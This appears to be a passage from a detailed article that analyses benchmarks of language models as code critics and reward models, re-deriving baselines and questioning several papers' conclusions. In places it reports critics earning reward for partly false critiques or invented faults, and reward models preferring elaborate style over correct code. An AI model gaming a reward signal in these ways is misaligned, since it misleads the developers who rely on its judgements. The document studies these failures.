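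Of the 464 candidates, 172 are correct and 292, or 62.93%, are wrong. A judge that always answers "wrong" catches every faulty program, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of programs that really are wrong, 0.6293. Its F1 is therefore

2 × 0.6293 × 1 / (0.6293 + 1) = 0.772

or 77.2 on the scale of the table. Only GPT-4 scores higher. GPT-3.5, the second-best model, falls four points short of a rule that never looks at the code.

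Lin and colleagues compare the models with a lower baseline of 55.73, which is what a coin toss would score with a recall of 0.5 and the same precision. Nine of the 15 models score below it.

These baselines undermine the paper's conclusion that models critique code better than they write it. Twelve of the 15 models do have a critique F1 above their writing score, but the F1 is measured on a question with two possible answers, while the writing score is accuracy on a task where guessing scores zero. LLaMA-2 7B Chat seems far better at critique, with 54.43 against 20.69, but guessing by coin flip would produce a wider gap, with 55.73 against zero. Six of the twelve models had a critique F1 below that of the coin flip.

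A fairer comparison would use the accuracy of the verdicts. Lin and colleagues give only F1 for the code part, but it is possible to work out limits for the accuracy. If T is the number of wrong programs that a judge catches and E is the number of its mistaken verdicts of either kind, then

F1 = 2T / (2T + E)

GPT-4 cannot have caught more than 292 wrong programs, so an F1 of 0.9136 allows it at most 55 mistakes. If it never rejected a correct program, it made about 46. Its accuracy was therefore between 88% and 90%. For weaker judges, the limits are wider:

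| | Writing | Critique F1 | Possible accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "wrong" | – | 77.2 | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 74.57 | 91.36 | 88–90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.32 | 73.13 | 58–73% |
| Mixtral 8×7B Instruct | 51.08 | 67.38 | 51–69% |
| Vicuna 33B | 27.16 | 65.23 | 48–68% |
| Phi-2 | 50.22 | 12.14 | 6–41% |

(The limits assume that every answer counted as one of the two verdicts. The lower ones apply only if the judge rejected every correct program, which is unlikely.)

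GPT-4 could clearly judge code, but it is doubtful that it judged code better than it wrote it. Always answering "wrong" produces 172 mistakes, an accuracy of 63%. GPT-4 made 46 to 55 mistakes, roughly 70% fewer. It solved 75% of the problems when writing code, where the baseline is close to zero. Measured as improvement over these baselines, the two abilities are about level. A low F1 does not prove that the other models judged worse than always answering "wrong". GPT-3.5's accuracy may have been as high as 70%, or it may have been below 63%.

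*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) makes the same comparison, starting from the premise that critiquing is easier than answering. It reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, while its verdicts in critiques agreed with those of a much stronger model 95.3% of the time. The gap is striking, but here too, one would need to know how often a judge that always gave the same verdict would have agreed with the stronger model.

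### How the prompt changes the score

Because F1 is calculated only for the class "wrong", it depends heavily on how readily a judge rejects code, which the prompt can change. Across all five domains, 51.63% of answers were wrong. Vicuna 13B called 22.04% of all answers wrong when Lin and colleagues asked for only a verdict, and 4.8% when they also asked for an analysis. Its F1 fell from 40.99 to 11.84, but it seems unlikely that asking for an analysis removed most of its ability to judge answers.

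The code results come from prompts with worked examples, which Lin and colleagues preferred because they found the other prompts erratic. One of these examples is faulty, at least as printed. Its program should check whether any two words in a list have similar lengths, but it uses a variable `j` that it never defines, so it would crash on any list that isn't empty. The prompt describes two nested loops, though the program has only one. It also presents the program as correct, so a judge that learned from this example would learn to overlook an obvious fault.

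The baseline and the choice of prompt also weaken the paper's evidence that special training makes better critics. Over all domains, Auto-J and UltraCM, two 13-billion-parameter models with such training, scored 65.29 and 61.11, ahead of GPT-3.5's 59.88 with worked examples. But GPT-3.5 scored 69.94 when the researchers asked it only for a verdict, and always answering "wrong" would score 68.1 on the same measure, more than either trained critic. Both trained critics did beat Vicuna 13B, a model of the same size, which scored 46.05 with worked examples, but it is unclear how much of that gain came from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to say "wrong".

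### GPT-4 as judge and as labeller

Lin and colleagues took more care over the labels than Google had. They ran the tests, then asked GPT-4 whether each candidate was correct. When GPT-4 and the tests disagreed, a person decided.

CriticBench includes an example from HumanEval. The task is to return the words of a sentence whose lengths are prime numbers, and the sentence can have up to 100 characters. The candidate program keeps a word only if its length is 2, 3, 5 or 7. It passes all the tests because none of them contains a longer word of prime length. Given the word "programming", which has 11 letters, it returns nothing. GPT-4 judged the program wrong, the reviewer agreed, and the final label is "wrong".

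The drawback of using GPT-4 to check the labels is that it is also one of the judges. If the tests missed a fault and GPT-4 detected it, the researchers could correct the label, and GPT-4 would probably earn a point when it judged the program again. If GPT-4 missed the fault too, nobody reviewed the program and the label stayed "correct". GPT-4 then earned a point for calling the program correct, while a judge that found the fault lost one. GPT-4 also wrote some of the programs, and a model may well miss the same fault as writer, label checker and judge.

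This probably raised GPT-4's score, but it can't explain much of GPT-4's lead. By the limits worked out above, GPT-4 judged at least 68 more programs correctly than GPT-3.5 did. Even if every bad label had given GPT-4 a point and taken one from GPT-3.5, more than 30 of the 464 programs would need bad labels to produce that difference. The effect matters more when models have similar scores, and no other model in this table scores close to GPT-4.

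### Correcting the candidate

Of the 464 candidate programs, 172 already worked, so a model that changed nothing would get a correction score of 37.07. After correction, GPT-4 had 354 working programs, eight more than when it wrote its own from scratch. GPT-3.5 had 287, which was 30 fewer than when it wrote its own. The faulty candidates may have misled it.

Vicuna 33B has the fourth-best critique score, but only 102 of the candidate programs worked after it revised them, 70 fewer than before. It must have broken many correct programs, which fits the suspicion that its F1 came largely from a tendency to reject code. LLaMA-2 7B has the worst critique score, but 176 programs worked after its revisions. It recognised fewer than 20 of the 292 faulty programs, and it probably did better than Vicuna at this stage because it left most of the candidates alone.

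Lin and colleagues conclude that in code, unlike in maths, correction helps whenever a model's own writing score is higher than the original candidates' score. Phi-2 is an exception. It solved 50.22% of the problems itself, but its revisions lowered the share of working programs from 37.07% to 35.34%.

### Solving, judging and correcting the same question

The findings on how the three abilities overlap cover all five domains, so they are only indirect evidence about code. Lin and colleagues checked for each question whether a model solved it, judged the candidate answer correctly and produced a correct revision. Models always got only the verdict right on many questions. The researchers take this to mean that models have knowledge they do not express when writing or correcting answers.

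Guessing would produce the same pattern. If a model fails half of the questions and decides each verdict by coin toss, it will judge the candidate correctly on half of the questions it failed, or a quarter of all questions. Unless it also corrects those candidates, it will seem able to judge these questions but not solve them.

Models also misjudged the candidate on some questions that they solved and corrected. This fits what Zhao and colleagues observed, but neither this result nor their figures establish how much solving a problem helps with judging.

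The overlap grew with model size, and Lin and colleagues conclude that larger models are more consistent. Higher scores alone would increase the overlap. If a model succeeds at each of the three tasks half of the time, and the results are unrelated, it will succeed at all three or fail at all three on 25% of questions. With an 80% success rate on each task, this rises to 52%.

### Models judging one another

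Lin and colleagues also compared how well models judged answers written by different models, again across all domains. Stronger models were better critics, and the answers of weaker models were easier to judge. When judging a stronger model's answers, some weaker models scored nearly as well as the stronger model did when judging its own answers, or even better.

The second of these findings may come partly from the metric. Weak models give more wrong answers, and the F1 for "wrong" rises with the share of wrong answers even if the judge has no skill. A coin toss scores 62 on a set in which 80% of the answers are wrong, and 33 on one in which 25% are. This difference in shares does not affect the comparison between a model and its weaker critic, because both judge the same answers. But a critic that rejects more answers can get a higher F1 without being better at telling right answers from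 wrong ones, especially when compared with a model that tends to approve its own answers.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) avoids the first problem because it measures what share of the wrong answers each judge catches. It used difficult maths questions, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges. All three caught errors more easily in answers by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, so this part of the pattern does not depend on F1. Gemini did worst on its own answers, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors may be hard for any judge to see. Claude Sonnet 4 could not reliably find errors in the stronger models' answers, which goes against the idea that a weaker critic can often judge a stronger model's work.

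Training models specifically to critique may make their critiques more useful. *RefCritic* (2025) found that strong models gained little or nothing on a maths contest from critiquing their own solutions. But critiques from a smaller model trained for the task raised the accuracy of QwQ, a larger thinking model, by 1.5% over a majority vote among its answers.

It is still unclear whether a different model reviews code better than the model that wrote it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared ten ways of arranging a review, and the three with the highest F1 all used a different model as reviewer. The best reached 32.3%, against 28.6% for one in which the model reviewed its own work, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The choice of outside reviewer may matter more, since a lightweight one reached only 24.0%, though even this 8.3-point gap would not remain significant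 after correcting for the number of comparisons.

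## CodeCriticBench and tests of whether a critique helps fix the code

CriticBench scores only a critic's verdict, but other benchmarks also score the explanation. CodeCriticBench, published in 2025, is a benchmark of code critiques with a basic and an advanced level. There are two main ways to score an explanation. A grader can compare it with a reference critique, or a generator (here, the model that writes and revises the program) can use it to revise the program, which is then tested to see whether it works.

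### One false critique, scored in different ways

Suppose a critic reads the staircase candidate `(n + 1) // 2`, which fails for even N, and writes, "Wrong. When N is odd, the rounding loses one of the ways up." The critic correctly judges the code to be wrong but misidentifies the bug. When N is odd, n + 1 is even, so no rounding occurs.

| Method | Score for this critique |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Full marks |
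| Comparison with a reference critique | Low, because it misses the real bug and invents another |
| Revision, if the generator follows the critique | None: without rounding, the program returns 1.5 for N = 2 |
| Revision, if the generator ignores the critique and solves the problem afresh | Full marks: `n // 2 + 1` passes the tests |

Scoring a critique by whether the revised code works depends partly on the generator, which can be strong enough to fix the code despite a bad critique or too weak to fix it even with a good one. To separate the critique's effect from the generator's ability, researchers also need to have the generator revise its code without a critique.

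### CriticEval: comparing critiques with a reference

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the first method. It is dated, since its models are from 2024 or earlier. Two of its nine tasks concern code, with problems from MBPP and HumanEval. Both tasks show the critic the code, but only one also shows what happened when the program ran. The researchers chose problems that some models with 70 billion parameters had failed, and collected programs of low, medium and high quality. The task without execution results also includes correct programs.

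GPT-4-turbo was given a correct solution and drafted the reference critiques, which people then checked and revised. To grade a new critique, GPT-4-turbo compares it with the reference and gives it a score from 1 to 10. The reference counts as an 8, so a better critique can score higher. Across all nine tasks, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human scores, compared with 0.79 for the average person. Without the references, the correlation fell to 0.47.

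GPT-4-turbo led on both code tasks, followed by GLM-4 and Qwen-Max. Eight of the models, or close versions of them, also appear in CriticBench, so it is possible to compare their critiques with their writing. The last column is the average mark on the two code tasks:

| | Writing (CriticBench) | Verdict F1 (CriticBench) | Written critique (CriticEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.57 | 91.36 | 7.3 |
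| GPT-3.5 | 68.32 | 73.13 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral 8×7B Instruct | 51.08 | 67.38 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 37.07 | 57.79 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 27.16 | 65.23 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA-2 13B Chat | 25.86 | 54.77 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 20.69 | 54.43 | 1.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.69 | 29.83 | 1.8 |

The three models that write code best are also the three best critics, in the same order. The other five have nearly the same critique score, so their order means little. Vicuna 33B's verdict F1 is close to Mixtral's, but its written critiques score half as high. This supports the suspicion that it did well on verdicts mainly because it tended to reject code.

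GPT-4's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because GPT-4-turbo drafted the references, graded the critiques and competed as a critic. Even so, its critiques of correct answers averaged only 6.1 across all tasks, compared with 7.9 to 8.4 for flawed answers, depending on the quality of the answer. This may be partly because it invented faults. Lan and colleagues list this as a common failure and found that it usually led to low marks, although critiques missed real errors more often.

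They also tested whether critiques helped models revise their answers. On the maths and code tasks together, the average pass rate after revision was 14.4% with no critique, slightly lower at 13.0% with the model's own critique, and 43.7% with the reference critiques. The large gain from the reference critiques is harder to interpret because their author had seen the correct solution and may have revealed parts of it.

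### CTRL: rewarding a critic for successful revisions

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to help a generator revise its code, and tested the critic on the same task. Their method, CTRL, starts both the critic and the generator from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code model with 32 billion parameters, but trains only the critic. The critic writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict.

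Training has two stages. In the first, the model writes critiques with hints from test results, such as the input on which a program failed. The researchers then remove the hints and fine-tune the critic on these critiques, so that it learns to write similar ones without test results.

In the second stage, the critic writes a group of eight critiques for each program. The generator revises the program once for each, and a critique earns a reward R of 1 if the new version passes every test and 0 otherwise. The training signal compares each critique with the rest of its group:

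A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight critiques lead to a working program, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Those two get a signal of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so the critic becomes more likely to write critiques like the successful ones. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program. The reward doesn't depend directly on the verdict or on whether the explanation is true.

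The table shows the percentage of problems solved after one round of critique and revision, without access to the tests. CodeContests has hard competition problems, LiveCodeBench has recent ones, and MBPP+ has simple exercises.

| Generator | Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None (first attempt) | 7.88 | 30.54 | 77.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36 | 32.14 | 77.83 |
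| Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-4o | 10.67 | 32.32 | 77.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | CTRL | 11.76 | 33.21 | 78.84 |
| GPT-4o | None (first attempt) | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 |
| GPT-4o | Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24 | 35.36 | 76.67 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 20.97 | 34.82 | 77.41 |
| GPT-4o | CTRL | 23.03 | 33.39 | 77.83 |

With Qwen2.5-Coder as generator, CTRL did best on all three benchmarks, but its gain was large only on CodeContests, where it reached 11.76%. An untrained critic needed to see the test results to match that figure. After five rounds, CTRL's result on CodeContests rose to 16.24%, while its results on the other two benchmarks hardly changed.

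CTRL's lead over GPT-4o as a critic is much less certain. The reported percentages are consistent with five runs on each of 165 CodeContests problems and 112 LiveCodeBench problems. If those were the test sizes, then with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator, CTRL's critiques led to nine more working programs than GPT-4o's out of 825 on CodeContests, and five more out of 560 on LiveCodeBench. Xie and colleagues also did not test revision without a critique, so it is unclear how much of any gain comes from the second attempt alone.

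One of CTRL's sample critiques from LiveCodeBench identifies a real bug but also includes a false claim. The program should count the substrings of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones, but it counts a substring twice if it meets both conditions. The critique correctly points out the double counting, then wrongly adds that the program fails to consider every substring. Its suggested fix is to check all substrings with nested loops. That would work, but slowly, so the revised program could pass the tests and earn a reward for a partly false critique. Slow fixes like this may also help explain why 16.61% of programs on LiveCodeBench timed out after CTRL's critiques, compared with 10.54% of first attempts.

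### Do better verdicts mean more useful critiques?

Xie and colleagues also measured the verdicts on CodeContests. They report one F1 for programs that pass the tests and another for those that fail, but the two columns are probably swapped. Only 7.88% of first attempts pass, and the published values are impossible for so small a class. If the columns are exchanged, it is possible to calculate what share of the working programs each critic accepted:

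| Critic | Macro F1 | Working programs accepted (calculated) | Repaired | Broken | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.19 | 66% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| Fine-tuned only | 68.55 | 37% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| CTRL, both stages | 69.10 | 63% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

"Repaired" and "broken" are shares of all problems, so the last column equals 7.88% plus "repaired" minus "broken", apart from rounding. A critic that always answered "wrong" would have a macro F1 of 48.

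A higher macro F1 did not guarantee more useful critiques. Fine-tuning the critic raised its F1 by seven points, but the generator solved no more problems than it had with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning then added only half a point of F1 but raised the share of solved problems by 3.4 points.

The calculated column suggests why. The fine-tuned critic rejected almost two thirds of the working programs, and the generator broke many of them while trying to fix faults that did not exist. This did little to lower the critic's F1, because it also wrongly accepted far fewer faulty programs than the untrained critic did. The content of the critiques must have mattered as well as the verdicts, because the untrained critic accepted about as many working programs as CTRL, yet its critiques led the generator to break twice as many.

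More accurate verdicts can still help with revision. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that critics rewarded only for successful revisions on maths problems tended either to encourage the generator to leave its answers alone or to push it to change too many, depending on the exact reward. The researchers therefore trained a critic on verdicts first and added the reward for revisions afterwards. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, the critic's verdicts were 85.2% accurate and the generator reached 58.4% after revision, compared with 71.4% and 53.9% for the CTRL method. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) uses the same order of training for critics of generated web pages, so that the critic's standard of correctness is stable before its reward depends on revisions.

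However, rewarding correct verdicts does not prevent false explanations. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) train a critic and a generator together, and the generator uses the critic's signal only when the critic agrees with the test results. They report that this produces better code on eight benchmarks than training without a critic. But the false staircase critique would probably pass this filter, because its verdict agrees with the tests.

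### Weaker and smaller critics

A critic can help a generator that writes better code than the critic does. On CodeContests, GPT-4o solved 20.61% of problems on the first attempt, and Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.88%. The CTRL critic, built on Qwen2.5-Coder, raised GPT-4o's score to 23.03% after one round of critique and 25.45% after five. With its own critiques, GPT-4o reached 20.97% after one round and was back to 20.61% after five.

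The other benchmarks provide less evidence about weaker critics, because the two models wrote code about equally well on them. On LiveCodeBench, CTRL helped GPT-4o less than the untrained critic did, and on MBPP+ no critic made much difference. CTRL learned from Qwen2.5-Coder's revisions, so some of its advice may suit that generator better than it suits GPT-4o.

Xie and colleagues also tried smaller critics, using untrained Qwen2.5-Coder models that could see test results. The table shows the relative change in the number of CodeContests problems solved:

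| Generator | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33% | +22% | −11% |
| 14B | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32B | 0% | +30% | +50% |

They conclude that critics less capable than their generators usually make the results worse, but their own figures don't support this well. In the three cases where the critic was smaller than the generator, the result fell once, stayed the same once and rose by 30% once. Each generator also probably solved only about ten problems at first, judging by the exact percentages, which are multiples of a ninth, an eleventh and a tenth. A change of 9% would then be a single problem.

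### Does learning to critique improve writing?

If judging and writing draw on the same ability, training a model to judge code should also help it write code. *Critique-Coder* (2025) tested this by rewarding a model for correct verdicts during part of its training. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than a version trained only to write code. But a version trained only on critiques wrote worse code than the one trained only to write it.

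## The code subsets of reward-model benchmarks

Xie and colleagues could reward their critic by running tests. But many programming requests come without tests, so developers often rely on a reward model instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a chat model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores broken code highly, the chat model learns to write broken code. Several benchmarks therefore test reward models on code.

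### How a reward model learns its score

Training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Usually a person made the choice, sometimes another language model. Developers take an existing language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that returns a single number r, and train it until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers. In the usual method, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe, the scores of two answers determine the probability that people prefer the first:

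P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Training minimises the loss

L = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_preferred))

Suppose a training pair consists of two staircase programs, with the correct `n // 2 + 1` as the preferred answer and the faulty `(n + 1) // 2` as the rejected one. Three invented pairs of scores show how the loss behaves:

| Score of correct program | Score of faulty program | P (correct one preferred) | Loss |
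|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 38% | 0.97 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss is large when the order is wrong and close to zero once the gap is wide, so the model learns most from the pairs it gets wrong.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged, so a score of 2.0 does not mean "correct", and a reward model trained this way has no built-in threshold for rejecting a program. The benchmarks therefore use pairs of programs and count the reward model as right if it gives the correct program the higher score. The model scores each program separately, so it cannot have a position bias.

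The formula has no term for correctness. If the people who chose the answers preferred long ones, the model learns to give long answers higher scores. In an example about Schrödinger's cat from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation, 4.47 to a copy with one wrong word, and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake.

### Comparing a reward model's judging with writing

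A reward model that outputs only a score can't write code, so it has no benchmark result for code generation. Readers can look up the result for the model it was built from, but the further training may have changed how well the reward model judges code.

Chat models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) avoid this problem. DPO trains a chat model on the preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The resulting model still writes code, and one can calculate an implicit reward for any program y from the probabilities that the model assigns to it before and after training:

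r = β log(probability after / probability before) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. If training made the correct staircase program three times as likely and the faulty one twice as likely, the correct one has the higher implicit reward, since log 3 is greater than log 2.

The other option is to give an ordinary chat model both programs and ask which is better. The benchmarks include all three kinds of judge but score them differently, which can affect the ranking.

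### RewardBench: a working program and a buggy copy

RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, covers chat, safety and reasoning. Its code part comes from HumanEvalPack, which has the 164 HumanEval problems in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Each problem has a working program and a buggy version in each language, which makes 984 pairs. The two programs often differ by only one or two tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. For example, one might have `n // 2 + 1` where the other has `n // 2 - 1`.

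The table shows the average over the six languages and the range between them, in percent:

| | Kind of judge | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | chat model | 98.1 | 96.0–99.4 |
| GPT-4o | chat model | 97.3 | 93.9–98.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | chat model | 96.3 | 94.5–98.2 |
| ArmoRM 8B | reward model | 96.0 | 92.1–98.2 |
| FsfairX 8B | reward model | 95.0 | 91.5–97.6 |
| Tülu 2 70B | DPO model | 91.8 | 86.0–93.9 |
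| Llama 3 70B | chat model | 90.9 | 88.7–92.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | chat model | 88.4 | 86.0–92.1 |
| Tülu 2 13B | DPO model | 86.3 | 83.5–90.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | chat model | 83.5 | 81.1–86.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | chat model | 77.6 | 72.3–83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | chat model | 75.5 | 73.5–77.7 |

The set was saturated by mid-2024. GPT-4 Turbo got only one of the 164 Python pairs wrong and about 19 of all 984. An earlier preview version of GPT-4 got about 24 of the 984 wrong, and a difference of five pairs is too small to show which model judges better. Today's models are much stronger than both, so the set can no longer rank the best ones.

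Within each family of chat models, larger models judged better, as in CodeJudge-Eval. Claude 3 Opus beat Sonnet, which beat Haiku, and Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B.

Results for the DPO models were less consistent. Tülu 2, which builds on Llama 2, improved from 80.0% at 7 billion parameters to 86.3% at 13 billion and 91.8% at 70 billion. Qwen1.5 Chat barely improved over a similar range, scoring 87.1% at 7 billion, 87.5% at 14 billion and 88.3% at 72 billion. The largest of these Qwen models probably writes clearly better code than the smallest, but it scored only 1.2 percentage points higher on this test.

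Tülu 2 13B also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by almost nine points. Tülu is built on LLaMA-2 13B, which solved 25% of the code problems in CriticBench, while GPT-3.5 solved 68%. The scoring method may explain why Tülu scored higher as a judge even though its base model is much worse at writing code. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of individual tokens, so a single odd token can lower it directly. GPT-3.5 had to find that token, decide whether it was a bug and state its choice.

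A high score on such pairs may not prove that a model can judge whether code is correct. Most published programs work, so a program with one altered token may look unusual to a language model. The model could then prefer the original without working out what either program does.

One result suggests that something other than correctness can determine which program a reward model prefers. A small DeBERTa-based reward model from OpenAssistant preferred the working program in all 164 Python pairs but in only one of the 164 C++ pairs. A difference this large is unlikely to come from how well the model understands the two languages. The model may have reacted to a surface feature that distinguishes the two versions, or something may have gone wrong in the evaluation. Its 64% average over the six languages would, by itself, suggest a mediocre judge.

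RewardBench's reasoning score is a poor guide to how well a model judges code, because it gives equal weight to code and maths. GPT-4 Turbo is 11 points better than Qwen1.5 Chat 7B on code, but it scored only 67.3% on maths, so its reasoning score is lower (82.7% against 90.4%). The maths pairs set a reference answer written by a person against a wrong answer written by a model, so a preference for either writing style can raise or lower the score.

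### RM-Bench: the same answer in three styles

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to separate correctness from style. They also started from the 984 HumanEvalPack prompts, but had GPT-4o write several answers to each and ran unit tests on them. They kept one passing and one failing answer per prompt and dropped prompts where all the answers passed or all failed, which left 228 pairs. GPT-4o probably solved most of the dropped problems every time, so the remaining ones are likely to be harder than average.

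GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a judge can't pick the right one by recognising the style of a stronger model. The faults are also GPT-4o's own mistakes rather than deliberately inserted bugs. In one example, a function has to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in `round`, which rounds halves to the nearest even number and returns 14. Nothing in the program looks odd, so a judge has to know how `round` behaves to spot the error. Two of the three versions of this answer also include the false claim that `round` does what the problem requires, which may mislead a judge further.

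GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and used Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. Liu and colleagues had it produce two more versions of each answer, one without Markdown and one that was also shorter. In the code part, the correct answers average 664 tokens with Markdown, 628 without and 503 in the short version. In the short version of the rounding example, GPT-4o changed part of the correct program as well as the text around it. Liu and colleagues don't describe running the tests again after GPT-4o rewrote the answers, so some labels may have become wrong.

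Three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one make nine comparisons per problem. Liu and colleagues average them in three groups:

- Easy accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal accuracy covers the three in which both answers have the same style.
- Hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

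A reward model that adds 0.2 points for correctness and 0.5 for each step up in style would score the correct answer higher in every easy and normal comparison but in none of the hard ones. Its average accuracy would be 67%, even though it always scores correct code above faulty code in the same style.

The table shows results on the code part for eight of the 36 models, along with a trivial strategy:

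| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more elaborate answer | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Nemotron 340B | 69.0 | 60.5 | 48.5 | 59.4 |
| GRM Llama 3 8B (sftreg) | 70.8 | 58.0 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Eurus 7B | 80.7 | 58.5 | 31.4 | 56.9 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 54.5 |
| Mistral 7B for DPA | 48.7 | 54.5 | 58.5 | 53.9 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 78.8 | 53.7 | 27.1 | 53.2 |
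| Tülu 2.5 13B, Chatbot Arena votes | 83.9 | 50.6 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| SteerLM 70B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 36.7 | 48.7 |

(The trivial strategy guesses when both answers have the same style.)

On hard accuracy, 32 of the 36 models scored below 50%. Skywork scored 30.7% on the hard comparisons but 75.9% on the easy ones, a pattern that a strong bias toward elaborate answers would produce. Scores below 50% therefore don't mean that the models systematically mistake wrong code for correct code. The other four models scored above 50% on the hard comparisons but below 50% on the easy ones, so they seem to have been biased toward plain answers. High hard accuracy indicates a good judge only if easy accuracy is also high.

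The average is the better measure of code judging, because a preference for either style raises accuracy on one group of comparisons and lowers it on another. By this measure, few models showed any ability to judge the code. If the 228 pairs are treated as independent, the standard error is at most 3.3 points, and only five of the 36 models scored more than two standard errors above 50%. This test is somewhat generous to the models, since the same problem can appear in several languages and the pairs are therefore not fully independent. Six models averaged below 50%, but by no more than chance could explain.

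The Tülu model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chat models, averages 50.0%. It learned from those votes to favour elaborate answers, but apparently learned nothing that helped it recognise correct code, at least for problems of this kind.

Liu and colleagues warn that reward models with such low hard accuracy may misdirect a chat model's training. The risk may be smaller for code than the hard scores suggest, because chat models tend to write all their code answers in much the same style. For this reason, Liu and colleagues use normal accuracy when they relate code scores to training results. But a reward model with a normal accuracy of 55% would still be a poor guide for training.

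### The same problems, very different scores

Ten reward models and DPO models appear in both benchmarks. The table shows their averages on the two code parts:

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX 8B | 95.0 | 54.8 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 93.8 | 52.7 |
| Mistral RM for RAFT | 93.2 | 52.6 |
| Eurus 7B | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 92.7 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B Unified | 92.1 | 51.7 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 87.4 | 51.6 |
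| Tülu 2 13B | 86.3 | 51.8 |
| Mistral 7B for DPA | 76.0 | 53.9 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | 74.8 | 51.3 |

All ten models did far worse on RM-Bench, although both benchmarks draw on the same 164 problems. Style can't explain this, because normal accuracy, measured by comparing answers in the same style, was just as low. RM-Bench uses different wrong programs and a selection of harder problems. These models evidently find it much easier to spot the altered token in a program that otherwise works than a mistake that a strong model made while trying to solve the problem.

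The two rankings also agree only loosely. The squared rank differences add up to 86, which gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × 86 / (10 × 99) = 0.48

With ten models, a value of this size could easily arise by chance. Most differences on RM-Bench are smaller than the sampling error, so the measured rankings would probably differ even if the underlying order were the same.

RM-Bench also has a comparison that bears on whether writing ability helps with judging. The Tülu team had trained both a DPO model and a pure reward model on each of four sets of preferences. The DPO model, which can still write code, had the higher code average each time:

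| Preferences used in training | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| StackExchange | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| Nectar | 52.6 | 49.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 50.5 | 50.0 |

The largest gap is 3.1 points, or about seven of the 228 problems, and all eight models score close to chance. Liu and colleagues think the DPO models benefit from the comparison with the model before training. Across all domains, the DPO models' scores fell sharply when the calculation left this comparison out.

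### Does a better reward model train a better programmer?

Liu and colleagues present RM-Bench as a reliable way to choose a reward model for training. They examined chat models trained with each of the four pure reward models from the comparison above. The correlation between the reward models' RM-Bench scores and the chat models' performance on maths, code and safety tasks was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench scores.

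This is weak evidence for what the paper calls a strong correlation. The p-values are consistent with a calculation from 12 data points, one for each of the four reward models in each of three domains. For code, the reward models' normal accuracies ranged from 49.1% to 53.7%, so their order is mostly noise. Liu and colleagues also report that reward models with higher scores were better at choosing among several answers to HumanEval problems, a task closer to what the benchmark measures.

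In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared reward models' benchmark scores with how people on Chatbot Arena voted on answers from the chat models trained with them. Among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a worse result after training. This doesn't necessarily contradict the weak positive correlation that Liu and colleagues found, since they measured performance on fixed tasks rather than by votes. Neither result supports choosing a reward model by its RewardBench score alone.

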